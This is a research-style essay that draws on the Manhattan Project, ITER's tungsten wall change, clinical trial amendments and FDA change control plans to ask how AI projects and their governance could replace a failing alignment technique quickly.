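Parallel development means funding two or more approaches at once so that one can replace another. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, developed the theory in the 1950s. They thought the Air Force tried to specify whole weapon systems before it knew enough. In 1958, Burton Klein and William Meckling contrasted two imaginary managers. Mr. Optimizer looks for the best design at the start, while Mr. Skeptic commits money in stages and reviews what he has learned before each stage.

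Nelson (1959) argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that a buyer may do better to start several designs and drop the weaker ones as estimates improve, because first estimates of a design's cost and performance are often badly wrong. Parallel work makes most sense, he wrote, when the project needs a large technical advance, nobody knows which option is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. He added that if time is not important, it is better to do more research before starting development.

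For example, suppose success is worth 100, developing each approach uses resources worth 10, and each approach independently has a 50% chance of working. Developing one approach has an expected net value of 50 − 10 = 40. With two, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so the chance of success rises to 75% and the expected net value rises to 75 − 20 = 55.

| Approaches developed at once | Chance that at least one works | Cost | Expected net value |
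|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 75% | 20 | 55 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 30 | 57.5 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 40 | 53.75 |

The second approach adds 25 for a cost of 10. The third adds only 12.5, and the fourth adds 6.25, which is less than its cost. RAND's researchers similarly concluded that extra approaches quickly lose value beyond three or four.

The alternative is to start the second approach only if the first fails. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, call this a sequential strategy. In the example, it has the same 75% chance of success but an average cost of only 15, so its net value is 60. Waiting is therefore better than working in parallel unless the delay reduces the value of a success to less than 80.

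A project can also back up its first approach at lower cost by spending 2 on the second approach at the start and the other 8 only if the first fails. The average cost is 16, which is 1 more than waiting. The early work is worth the extra 1 if it saves enough time to raise the value of a late success by more than 4. Neddermeyer's small group in 1943 was a backup of this kind.

All these figures depend on the approaches failing independently. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, two approaches succeed only 62.5% of the time, and the second is barely worth its cost. The Manhattan Project's most expensive backup was its plutonium programme, created in case uranium production failed. According to a history that Lenfle quotes, the two materials posed different problems: scientists knew uranium fairly well, but its useful form was hard to separate, while plutonium was easy to separate but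 almost unknown. Alignment techniques that share weaknesses would be poorer backups for one another.

Nelson's requirement that prototypes be cheap is much easier to meet for alignment techniques applied in post-training than for those that start in pretraining. In the Olmo 3 project, post-training took about nine of 56 days. Running a second post-training method on the same base model would therefore have added about 16% to the computing bill, while a second method that had to start at the beginning of pretraining would have doubled it.

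### What Lenfle adds

Nelson and later theorists mostly treated parallel development as a race in which managers eventually pick one winner. In 1942, Conant warned that by dropping a method too soon, the Manhattan Project's leaders might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Lenfle argues that the leaders eventually combined methods rather than choosing one. When two of their methods for producing uranium ran into trouble in 1944, they brought in a third that they had earlier rejected, and then used all three in sequence.

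They could do this because each method produced the same material, so the output of one could feed the next without changing either method. Lenfle suggests that combining methods depends on such simple connections. For the same reason, an AI project can put a new filter behind almost any model. Two training methods are harder to combine because both change the same network, and one can undo the other's effects, as happened in the dispatcher experiment.

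The project's leaders did drop some options. The Military Policy Committee cancelled one uranium method, the centrifuge, in November 1942 after its prototypes kept breaking. This is close to what Nelson recommended. But he used the bomb project to illustrate his theory, so the project's success is not independent evidence for it.

### Authority or preparation

The 1944 switch may have been fast because very few people had to agree to it. Lenfle calls powerful central management a "condition sine qua non" of handling several approaches, because somebody has to see the whole project and be able to move people between its parts. Conant's meeting took place six days after Oppenheimer's letter, and nobody had to ask Congress, a regulator or the university for approval.

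The other explanation is that a replacement already existed, with its own leader, staff and test sites. This probably saved more time than the quick decision did. If the decision had taken 45 days, as the three reviews did in the earlier invented example, the test would have come 39 days later. By July 1944 the laboratory had been working on implosion for 15 months. Even if only a third of that work was useful, starting from nothing would have added five months.

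Concentrated authority had also held implosion back. In 1943, one division leader's preference for the gun design was enough to keep Neddermeyer's implosion work small until von Neumann, whose reputation was much greater, took an interest. A project with few decision-makers can move fast once they are convinced, but if they aren't, a junior researcher with a good idea has few other people to take it to.

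The two explanations are hard to separate fully, because the people with authority had created the backup. Oppenheimer and Groves decided at the start that they couldn't rely on one design, and later gave implosion more staff while they still expected the gun to work. For an AI project, the early decision to develop a backup may be more useful to imitate than the later switch, because a chief executive can approve a switch in an afternoon but staff need much longer to gain experience with the new technique.

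Openness inside the laboratory probably also helped. The Army normally told people only what they needed for their own work, but Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium where any staff scientist could learn about the whole project's problems. Groves thought it mainly helped morale, but many of the people who moved to implosion in August must also have already learned something about it there.

There may have been more resistance to the switch than these accounts show. Hawkins was an administrator under Oppenheimer, and he admits that an official record has to leave out much of the clash of opinion.

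### How far the case carries

The measurement was almost impossible to dispute because the laboratory's own physicists had made it and repeated it for three months, getting the same result each time. Evidence against an alignment technique is seldom this clear, and its supporters can reasonably ask for more tests. Los Alamos shows how quickly leaders can act once they agree that a method has failed, but it offers little guidance on reaching that agreement.

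Money was also unusually plentiful. The Manhattan Project spent about $2.2 billion, according to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), and Groves considered time more important than money. Lenfle does not think this limits his findings, because large resources let the managers try a wider range of strategies. That is a fair defence of the case as a source of ideas, but a company with a fixed supply of processors can't use it to decide whether to reserve some of them for a technique it may never use.

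Secrecy removed most outside vetoes. According to the Department of Energy's history, secrecy let the project's leaders make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". A project that was run by many member governments, or that needed a regulator's approval first, could not switch designs like this.

Los Alamos differs most from an AI company in its goal. It wanted a weapon that worked, and its plutonium was useless without a new design, so everybody had a reason to hurry. An AI company whose alignment technique has failed may still have a capable model to sell, and the people with the authority to replace the technique might prefer to release the model as it is.

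In late 1942, Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's research in Chicago, was building the first nuclear reactor under a sports stadium there without having told Groves or the committee of scientists responsible for the research. When they found out, Groves and several scientists spent a few days checking the plan and concluded that the danger was small. The experiment went well, but Compton had accepted a risk on the city's behalf without asking anyone who could have refused.

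## ITER's change of wall material and plans for a joint AI project

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in the south of France: China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. In 2023, sixteen years after their agreement took effect, the project switched from beryllium to tungsten for the wall facing the hot fuel. Nobody at ITER has the authority that General Groves had over the Manhattan Project, so the case helps show whether a project with many owners can replace a technique late. Several researchers have considered developing advanced AI in a single national or international project, which could also have difficulty replacing a technique late.

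### Why ITER gave up beryllium

The ITER reactor is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a plasma (an electrically charged gas). The plasma is heated to more than 150 million °C so that hydrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. Panels line the chamber to absorb heat and radiation. Each weighs about 1.5 tonnes and has a layer of armour on the side facing the plasma.

*Change of Wall Material from Beryllium to Tungsten* (Loarte, Pitts et al., 2025) lists three main drawbacks of beryllium armour. Beryllium is toxic, and it melts at a relatively low temperature, so a sudden loss of control over the plasma could damage it. It also erodes quickly, and the eroded material traps tritium, a radioactive part of the fuel, inside the chamber. *Plasma-wall interaction impact of the ITER re-baseline* (Pitts, Loarte et al.) adds that ITER wanted a simpler way to demonstrate the reactor's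 safety and a material that would suit future power stations. Engineers had known about beryllium's toxicity for decades, so new information can't fully explain the timing of the change.

Tungsten also has drawbacks. A plasma can tolerate only about a thousandth as much tungsten as beryllium before it radiates away too much heat. ITER aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a ratio of ten. In the worst cases that Loarte and colleagues modelled, tungsten from the wall would raise the heating required to between 70 and 90 megawatts, and the ratio would fall to between 5.6 and 7.1. They expect operators to learn to control this, but ITER is adding heating equipment in case it takes time. Tungsten also doesn't remove stray oxygen from the chamber as beryllium does, so the reactor needs a new system for depositing boron on the wall. The new material is safer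 in several ways but may make the reactor perform worse at first, much like an alignment technique that makes a model safer but less capable.

Some of the evidence came from smaller tokamaks in China, France and Germany. When researchers at EAST, the Chinese machine, moved the heating away from the centre of the plasma, the plasma collapsed, which fits ITER's models. ITER will also test tungsten in its own reactor before relying on it. The first experiments will use a temporary wall without water cooling, so that if the plasma melts part of it, no water can leak into the chamber.

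### From proposal to working plan

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Pietro Barabaschi becomes Director-General and begins a reform of the project |
| 2023 | ITER chooses tungsten and reports the change to its Council |
| June 2024 | ITER proposes a new baseline, meaning an overall plan with a schedule and costs |
| November 2024 | The Council endorses the approach and approves a matching budget for 2025 |
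| 2025 | Europe signs its first contracts for small tungsten test pieces |
| 2035 | Research is due to start, with the temporary wall |
| 2039 | Operation with tritium is due to start, with the final wall |

World Nuclear News' *ITER delays revision of project's timeline* lists the change of wall material among several measures that Barabaschi reported to the Council, alongside repairs to faulty components and talks with the French nuclear regulator. The old schedule had already failed, partly because of the pandemic and partly because many components were the first of their kind. All seven members needed a new plan, and the change of material, which might have been hard to justify alone, became part of it.

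*ITER's new project baseline*, from the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM, puts full magnetic energy in 2036, three years later than previously planned, and operation with tritium in 2039, four years later. The change to tungsten did not cause most of this delay, since the project was already late.

The wall change's effect on cost is also hard to isolate. In September 2025, the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, reported that the estimated cost of Europe's share had risen about 19%, from €21.6 billion to €25.8 billion at 2024 prices, mainly because of the new baseline. The wall accounts for some of the increase because it requires 48 more gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves. The auditors also expect tungsten to improve safety and reduce costs in the long run.

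The project could change the armour this late partly because manufacturers add it last. Fusion for Energy, the agency that supplies Europe's share, explains in its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) that its factories first build the panel structures and then bond the armour to them. The factories could therefore keep building the structures while other engineers tested tungsten. An AI project can likewise change its post-training methods late, because it applies them after pretraining.

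The late change still wasted some work. *The ITER Tungsten First Wall* (Hunt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that manufacturers had finished more than half of the steel blocks that carry the panels. Some panels need thicker armour, and since nobody can reshape the blocks, engineers have to adjust the thickness of the panels instead. They also have to make tungsten versions of test panels that they had already built at full size in beryllium. Design, testing and manufacturing overlap, so a failed test could affect parts that a factory has already made.

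Engineers were still designing both walls in May 2026, according to *Physics basis and status of the ITER tungsten First Wall* (Pitts, 2026). Work on the rest of the reactor was going well. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that in July the project installed the sixth of the chamber's nine sections almost six months early.

### Who has to agree

The ITER Council represents all seven members and usually meets in June and November (ITER, *Governance week*, 2026). Under the ITER Agreement, the members must agree unanimously on the total budget and on how they share the costs. On most other matters they try to reach consensus and can fall back on a weighted vote. A change that fits within the budget can therefore pass despite an objection, but any member can veto a change that requires a larger budget. Europe, which pays about 45% of the construction costs, has the same veto as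 the other six members, which pay about 9% each.

Some members also need approval from bodies of their own that can veto a decision. The ITER Council agreed the previous baseline in 2016, but the European Commission, which represents the EU at ITER, needed permission from the EU's governments before it could formally approve the plan. The Commission set out the revised costs in June 2017. Fusion for Energy's *The EU Council mandates the Commission* (2018) reports that the governments gave permission in April 2018, ten months later.

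In 2024 the members avoided a similar wait by letting ITER and its suppliers use the new baseline as a working plan, without committing themselves to its overall cost. ITER (2025) calls this November 2024 decision "the adoption of the overall approach", while the auditors say that the Council had not formally approved the baseline more than a year later. The two descriptions are compatible, because members can accept a plan before they agree to pay for all of it. In its June 2026 report on the latest Council meeting, ITER (2026) said that the members had praised the progress under the new baseline, and it did not mention any further vote on it.

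A working plan lets engineers start sooner, but the members may later refuse to finish the work. The new baseline runs until 2059, but the ITER Agreement ends in 2042 and the Council can extend it by only ten years. The auditors warn that some members may not agree to an extension. France's permission for the site also requires the reactor to be operating by April 2037, which leaves about two years to spare.

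The French nuclear regulator can also stop work, and this probably encouraged the switch to tungsten, since one of ITER's reasons for the change was to make the reactor's safety easier to demonstrate. An outside body with a veto can therefore push a project towards a better method if the old one would be harder to get approved.

### Contributions in the form of components

Most members contribute their share of ITER mainly by supplying parts. The central organisation in France owns the design, but each member has an agency that orders its parts from companies at home. This arrangement spreads expertise among the members and makes the project easier to defend to taxpayers. Fusion for Energy, Europe's agency, cites a study that attributes about 39,000 job-years of work in Europe between 2018 and 2024 to the agency's spending.

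The arrangement also means that each design choice has a national supplier that could lose work if the design changes. Europe has to provide 212 wall panels, almost half the total, and in 2021 it signed contracts with manufacturers in Spain and France, who built factories to make them. If the 2023 decision had made those factories useless, Europe would have had a strong reason to oppose it. Instead, the manufacturers kept their work, and in 2025 each got a new contract for more panels. The switch to tungsten is therefore weak evidence that ITER could adopt a method that took work away from a member.

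A technical change can turn into a negotiation over industry, as happened with the extra gyrotrons. Fusion for Energy offered to supply up to 16 of the 48 in exchange for an equivalent cut in Europe's cash contribution, partly to strengthen the European companies that make them. Such a trade can win a member's support for a change, but negotiating it takes time, and the best supplier may not get the work.

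Even small transfers of work can go up to the Council. Europe was due to supply the rails that hold some of the heaviest parts inside the chamber, and it handed this job to the central organisation only after a Council meeting in November 2025. Procurement law is another obstacle. The auditors found that Fusion for Energy had substantially changed two building contracts without the new tender that the rules required. An agency that follows those rules may have to run a new tender whenever the central designers make a large enough change.

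Changes are easier before anyone has signed the main contract. In mid-2025 two companies finished prototypes of the pipes that carry cooling water to the wall, and the results showed that the design needed major changes. ITER reviewed a new design in October, and Fusion for Energy postponed the tenders for the affected parts. It kept buying steel, which the new design would also need. A joint AI project could similarly buy processors early and sign contracts for particular safety methods later.

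A member that supplies essential parts is also hard to exclude. Russia still has a role in ITER despite EU sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported in September. This protects the project from political disputes, but a member can also keep its veto after its relations with the others have worsened.

### A stronger Director-General

ITER once had much more trouble making decisions. In 2013 an outside team led by William Madia, a former director of US national laboratories, assessed its management and severely criticised it. The team wanted the members to replace the Director-General sooner, cut the number of senior managers and bring the national agencies into line with the central organisation.

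Bernard Bigot became Director-General in 2015 with more power than his predecessors. He could make technical decisions that the national agencies had to follow, and he chaired a new board that included the agencies' heads. The members also set up a reserve fund to pay for design changes. Authority alone could not solve the problem of cost, because an agency that has to pay for somebody else's design change will resist it even if it accepts that the change is right.

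ITER's earlier switch to tungsten in the divertor, the part at the bottom of the chamber that takes the most heat, gives a rough comparison. In 2011 ITER's staff proposed using tungsten there from the start instead of beginning with carbon. The Council agreed about two years later, in late 2013. Barabaschi took office in October 2022, the project chose tungsten for the wall the next year, and Europe began its testing programme in 2024.

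This looks faster, and a Director-General who can settle technical questions probably helped. But the earlier change had already made tungsten familiar, and by 2023 the members needed a new plan anyway. The 2015 powers seem to have made it easier to choose a new method, but the members still controlled the total budget, so paying for it still depended on seven governments.

### Who would decide in a single AI project

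In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes safeguards in case the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. She takes no position on whether the government should do this.

Her main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The project's staff would have to present a safety case to the board before and after pretraining, before using a model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or data. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed, and would otherwise have to stop.

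A veto usually keeps the old technique in use. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule, disagreement would instead stop the model, so people who wanted to continue would have a reason to look for a technique that convinced more of the board.

Suppose the board has seven members and requires five votes, and each member independently approves 80% of sound safety cases and 30% of unsound ones, like the reviewers in the earlier example. The board would approve about 85% of the sound cases and 3% of the unsound ones. With a simple majority of four, it would approve 97% and 13%. The supermajority blocks most of the unsound cases that a simple majority would approve, but it also rejects about one sound case in seven. That seems a good trade for a system that could cause a catastrophe, though the members' errors would probably not be fully independent.

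None of her proposed checkpoints is triggered by a change of training method. Staff could apparently switch techniques between checkpoints and defend the result at the next one, so the board would judge outcomes and stay out of technical choices. But a team that has won approval with one technique knows which arguments the board accepts, and it may keep that technique because a new one would need a new safety case.

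Hastings-Woodhouse also wants any member of the technical staff to be able to halt a training run through one designated colleague. Extending the halt would take increasingly senior approval, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume. The president could also order a halt. To keep other methods available, she recommends a separate team for each line of alignment research, with the option of merging teams if one approach looks especially promising. This would be the kind of parallel development that helped Los Alamos, provided each team has enough processors to produce results the board will believe.

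Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are much more pessimistic and consider a US national project unacceptably dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks AI could well cause human extinction. They would prefer governments to build the means to halt advanced AI development everywhere, and then halt it. Their agenda lists about 400 research questions, including how a national project could recognise that its own strategy was too dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints partly answer that question, but they depend on board members being willing to stop a project meant to win a race.

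The research organisation Forethought has suggested an international project modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American member began with about 61% of the votes. Major decisions, including the choice of satellite system, needed the largest member's share plus at least 12.5 percentage points, or about 73.5% of the votes. The United States could therefore block any such decision but could not make one alone. Partners that together held more than about 26.5% of the votes could also block one.

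This rule makes it easier to change a method than unanimity would. A country with 9% of the votes could not block a switch by itself, whereas at ITER it could if the switch needed a bigger total budget. But partners with few votes have less protection if the largest member wants to remove a safeguard.

### Applying ITER's record to AI

ITER's Council would be too slow to approve changes of alignment technique. The gaps between its meetings alternate between about five and seven months, so a newly validated method would wait about three months on average for the next one. In 2024, the members then spent another five months evaluating the new baseline. Together, the wait and a similar evaluation would take about eight months, or about seven times as long as the 35 days of technical work in the hypothetical project described earlier. Olmo 3's whole training run could have fit between two Council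 meetings.

ITER can tolerate this because it needs more than a decade to design, build and install a wall. An international AI project would need somebody with the authority to change techniques between council meetings, much as ITER's Director-General can make changes within limits. It would also need money set aside for these changes. Its council could decide what a technique must achieve and leave the choice of technique to that person.

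The form of the members' contributions would also matter. If one country supplied the post-training data and another the safety filters, replacing the filters would mean telling a government that the project no longer needed its work. Contributions of cash or processors would cause less difficulty, since any technique can use them. Software is easier to replace than a factory, so contributions might be less entrenched than at ITER, but a government could still care about its laboratory's prestige and its access to the model.

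The best argument for a single project is that it would have time to change course. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a project could set one standard for pausing without worrying that a less careful rival would gain an advantage. Anthropic gave this worry as its main reason for dropping its fixed commitment to pause. ITER has used its time this way, adding a temporary wall and more testing before its most demanding experiments.

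How much time a project has depends on which competitors are outside it. Barnett and Scher list maintaining a lead over other countries among the challenges for a US project, and they expect an arms race. A national project could therefore be as hurried as a company. An international project that included every serious competitor would have more time, but it would have to satisfy more governments. The auditors warn that even ITER could become less relevant if it takes too long, because of fusion projects elsewhere.

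A project without competitors might also be slow to learn that its method was poor. ITER could judge tungsten partly because laboratories in China, France and Germany tried it in their own tokamaks. Two groups independently developed inoculation prompting, and Anthropic was soon using it. If a single AI project absorbed all the researchers and processors, its leaders would have nobody else's results to compare with their own. Separate teams inside the project would help, but they would share a budget and a board that might already prefer one approach.

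Governments that set up a joint project could avoid some of this by leaving universities and independent laboratories free to train smaller models and publish their results. The project would still have to repeat the important tests on its main model. It would also have to let outsiders test its methods, which may be difficult if the governments want to keep those methods secret.

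## Clinical trials and medical software: changes after approval

Medical researchers often change a method after several independent bodies have approved it, and the resulting delays have been a subject of study for years. A large international trial can take most of a year to adopt one change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, British researchers added and dropped treatments within a single trial in weeks. The US Food and Drug Administration now lets some companies update the AI software in their medical devices without a new approval if it approved the update plan in advance.

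### Who has to approve a change to a trial

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by randomly choosing who receives it and comparing them with patients who don't. The trial's protocol sets out who can take part, what they receive, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse it. Researchers have to follow the approved version, so if they discover a better dose midway, they need an amendment before they can use it. *Common Clinical Trial Amendments, why they are submitted* explains that an amendment counts as substantial if it is likely to have a significant effect on participants' safety or on the trial's scientific value. Several bodies then have to agree to the change.

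| Body | What it checks | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor (the company or university responsible for the trial) | Whether the change is worth making | No amendment |
| National regulator | Safety and the quality of the evidence | The old protocol stays in that country |
| Ethics committee | Risks to participants and the terms of their consent | The old protocol stays at the hospitals it covers |
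| Hospital or clinic (the "site") | Budget, contract and staff | The old protocol stays there, or the site stops recruiting |

In Tsebelis's theory, any veto player can block a change for everyone. Most of these bodies can block one only in their own territory, so a single trial may run under two protocols at once.

Rules for changes after approval usually include an exception for emergencies. *The GUIDE-HF protocol*, for a heart failure trial in China, lets investigators depart from the protocol immediately to protect a participant, as long as they tell the ethics committee within 72 hours. An AI project could copy this rule for urgent safeguards, such as a new filter, and keep full review for all other changes.

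### How long an amendment takes

The best figures come from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. In its 2015 study, 57% of protocols had at least one amendment. The follow-up, *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact* (Getz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), covered 950 protocols and 2,188 amendments from 16 drug companies and research contractors, and found that the share had risen to 76%. The companies supplied and coded their own data, and the sample provides little evidence about trials that universities run.

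A change took an average of 260 days to implement. The Tufts group has defined the start of that period in two ways. Getz and colleagues count from when someone identifies the need for a change. *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (2023), an article by Getz in Applied Clinical Trials, also gives that definition, but elsewhere it counts from the company's final internal approval. If the second definition is correct, the 260 days exclude the time the company spent deciding whether to make the change.

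Both versions end with the last approval by an ethics committee, and most of the delay comes after the first committee has approved the change. On average, 215 days passed between the first and last approvals, and during that time some sites used the new protocol while others used the old one. The first committee therefore approved the change after roughly 45 days, close to the 48 days that British research authorities took on average in the year to March 2020.

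A single review is not especially slow, but a large trial needs many of them. The late-stage trials in the sample had an average of 120 sites in 14 countries. If each country had a 95% chance of finishing its review within 60 days, and the reviews were independent, the chance of all 14 finishing within 60 days would be only about 49% (0.95^14).

After ethics approval, a site may still need a new budget and sometimes a new contract, so a hospital's finance office can delay a trial even though most lists of who must approve one leave it out. *Navigating Protocol Amendments* (2026), from ACRP, a professional association for people who run trials, found that sites often hear about an amendment before they get the documents they need to price it. Amendments made before a site opens frequently delay its opening by more than 90 days.

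Minor changes take up a lot of reviewers' time. *Optimizing Palliative Cancer Surgery Trial Completion* reports that one American cancer trial made 133 changes in 37 submissions between 2015 and 2020. Of those changes, 68% were clarifications and only 8% altered the study's design. Britain's ethics committees reviewed 7,175 substantial amendments and 2,674 new studies in 2021/22, according to *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*. An AI company that sent every edit of its training plan to a safety committee could create a similar workload.

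Getz's article also says that enrolment took nearly three times as long in amended trials as in others. Amendments can't be the whole reason, because the amended trials were also larger and more complicated. Fewer than 2% of amendments paused recruitment or halted the trial, so patients usually kept joining under the old protocol while the new one was under review.

This system would cause even more trouble for the developer of a large AI model. A drug company can start using a new protocol in the first country that approves it, after about 45 days. An AI developer trains a single network for all countries, so it can't easily use the old method for France and the new one for Japan. If each country had to approve a new alignment technique, the developer would probably have to wait for the last approval before using it.

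### One protocol for many treatments

A platform trial compares several treatments under a single protocol, and researchers can add new treatments and drop ineffective ones while it runs, according to the trial registry ISRCTN. The University of Oxford sponsored a well-known example, RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19.

Its investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020, applied for approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. Martin Landray, one of the two chief investigators, told Pharmaceutical Technology that setting up a trial usually takes at least nine months. Everybody involved was in a hurry, but the trial also needed fewer approvals than most large ones. One national regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and one ethics committee covered all of its roughly 176 hospitals.

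The investigators also kept the trial simple. According to the James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform*, they accepted almost any patient with COVID-19, collected little data and used death from any cause as the main outcome. Overworked hospital staff could therefore take part, and the same forms would work for almost any drug.

An early version of the protocol included four treatments: a low-dose steroid, the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, the HIV drug combination lopinavir-ritonavir, and interferon beta. The next version replaced interferon beta with the antibiotic azithromycin, as *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* describes. The investigators added the arthritis drug tocilizumab in April and plasma from recovered patients in May. Over two years the trial tested 14 treatments in adults.

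The platform still needed amendments. The RECOVERY trial had reached version 28 of its protocol by 30 June 2025, an average of about one new version every ten weeks. Flexible designs may need more amendments than others. *Analysis of integrated clinical trial protocols in early phases* examined 2,969 trial applications and found an average of 1.9 substantial amendments for protocols that combined several early studies, compared with 1.2 for the rest. But RECOVERY's investigators did not have to build a new trial for each drug, since the hospitals, data systems and comparison group were already in place.

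An AI project could build something similar for alignment techniques, with a standard base model, a fixed set of tests and some reserved processors. Most of the work would be in the initial setup. After that, any new post-training method could enter the comparison with permission, without needing a new experiment of its own.

### The dexamethasone result

Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that hospitals had used for decades. *Clinical Evidence Informing Treatment Guidelines on Repurposed Drugs for Hospitalized Patients* recounts that in March 2020, guidelines from the World Health Organization and Germany advised against routine steroids for patients severely ill with COVID-19, citing known side effects and a lack of evidence. Trial investigators could still test the drug because nobody yet knew whether this advice was right.

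*Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that 2,104 patients were assigned to dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care alone. The overall death rates below come from *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients*, and the figures for the two smaller groups come from *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19*.

| Patients when they joined | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
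|---|---|---|
| All | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Not receiving oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |

Overall, the drug prevented about one death for every 36 patients treated, and about one for every eight patients on ventilators. It didn't benefit patients who didn't need oxygen, and may have harmed them.

*Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* notes that the trial had no placebo, so doctors and patients knew who was receiving the drug. This would have mattered more if the main outcome had been how patients felt rather than deaths, but doctors might still have treated the two groups differently in other ways.

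The investigators stopped assigning patients to dexamethasone on 8 June and announced the result on 16 June. The UK changed its clinical guidelines the same day.

### What the monitoring committee sees

While the trial was running, only an independent data monitoring committee saw the death rates for each treatment. The investigators did not know how the treatments were doing until shortly before they announced the results. The committee could advise them to stop or change part of the trial, but could not order them to. According to the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy*, if the committee thought the evidence on deaths was strong enough to change treatment nationally and worldwide, it would tell the steering committee, which would publish the results and amend the trial.

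Investigators who could see the results might lose patience with a drug that started badly, or put sicker patients into whichever group was doing better. Frequent checks also make false positives more likely. If a drug does nothing, a team that tests the results once, at the usual 5% level, has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If the team tests them ten times as the data accumulate and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 19%. RECOVERY's committee met every two weeks at first, so it decided not to recommend stopping early for benefit unless the fall in deaths was at least three standard errors, or about three times the typical chance variation. At that threshold, even 20 checks add few false positives.

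In May 2020 the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, tried to stop part of the trial. On 13 May, the committee saw slightly more deaths among patients on hydroxychloroquine, but the difference could easily have been chance. On 22 May, *The Lancet* published a study of hospital records that linked the drug to 34% higher mortality, and the MHRA told the investigators to immediately stop giving it to new patients. The investigators asked the committee to look at the trial's own data again, which it did over a holiday weekend. The committee refused to show the MHRA the death rates, and after some argument the MHRA let recruitment continue. By 4 June the trial had enough data to rule out even a modest benefit. On 5 June the investigators dropped the drug, and the journal retracted the study the same day.

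The MHRA could stop the work but hadn't seen the trial's own results, which were available only to a committee without that power. The regulator listened to the committee, and doctors got a clear answer about a drug that many of them were prescribing. It might have gone worse if the drug had been killing people, because the committee would have been asking everyone to trust figures that nobody else could see.

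On 28 May the data already favoured dexamethasone but suggested that it harmed patients who didn't need oxygen, so the committee wanted complete follow-up before anyone announced a result. An earlier announcement might have led doctors to give the drug to those patients.

A committee like RECOVERY's could keep an AI project's most important safety tests private and tell the training team only whether the results justified a change of technique. This would make it harder for the team to train the model to pass those particular tests. But the committee would probably share a weakness with RECOVERY's, whose members were nominated by the trial's chief investigators, because an AI company would presumably choose its own committee's members.

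### From evidence to practice

The often-repeated claim that research takes 17 years to reach patients comes mainly from a 2000 chapter by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, which estimated that it took 17 years for 14% of original research to benefit patients. They added up average delays for separate stages, such as publishing a paper and getting the finding into reviews and textbooks. For the final stage, they estimated how long each of nine well-established procedures, including flu vaccination and mammography, would take to reach half of the patients who needed it if its use grew at a steady rate.

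This is a weak basis for a general rule. Nine procedures are a small sample, and a target other than 50% would have given a different answer. In 2011, Zoë Slote Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant reviewed 23 studies of delays in medical research. They found that several gave a figure of 17 years but measured different parts of the process, so their agreement was largely a coincidence. The figure also includes years before anyone had convincing evidence, whereas adoption lag is counted only from validation.

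Dexamethasone has a much better record. Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*, studied patients on oxygen in 237 British hospitals. In the week before the announcement, 27.5% of them received a steroid. By January 2021, between 75% and 80% did. The guidelines changed in a day, but practice took about half a year to catch up. Even then, patients over 80 had about half the odds of getting the drug that patients under 50 had. Sensible medical judgement may explain some of that gap.

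Most treatments will take longer to adopt than dexamethasone, which was cheap and familiar and came when doctors had almost nothing else to offer. The delay after the announcement happened because thousands of doctors each had to change what they prescribed. An AI company has less of this problem because, once it has trained a new model, it can switch most of its users over in a few days.

### Approving a software change in advance

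The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software as a medical device if it diagnoses illness or guides treatment. The agency normally reviews a device once, and the maker has to apply again before making a significant change. This process suits a hip implant better than software that improves with more data. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers get some changes approved in advance, and Congress wrote the idea into law in 2022, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains.

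A predetermined change control plan makes this possible. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. One of the agency's examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | In the alarm example |
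|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker intends | Retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release the update, with pass marks set in advance | False alarms must fall significantly, and the share of emergencies detected must stay within a set margin of the original's |
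| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will limit the risks | The new model might miss emergencies, so testing must check for this |

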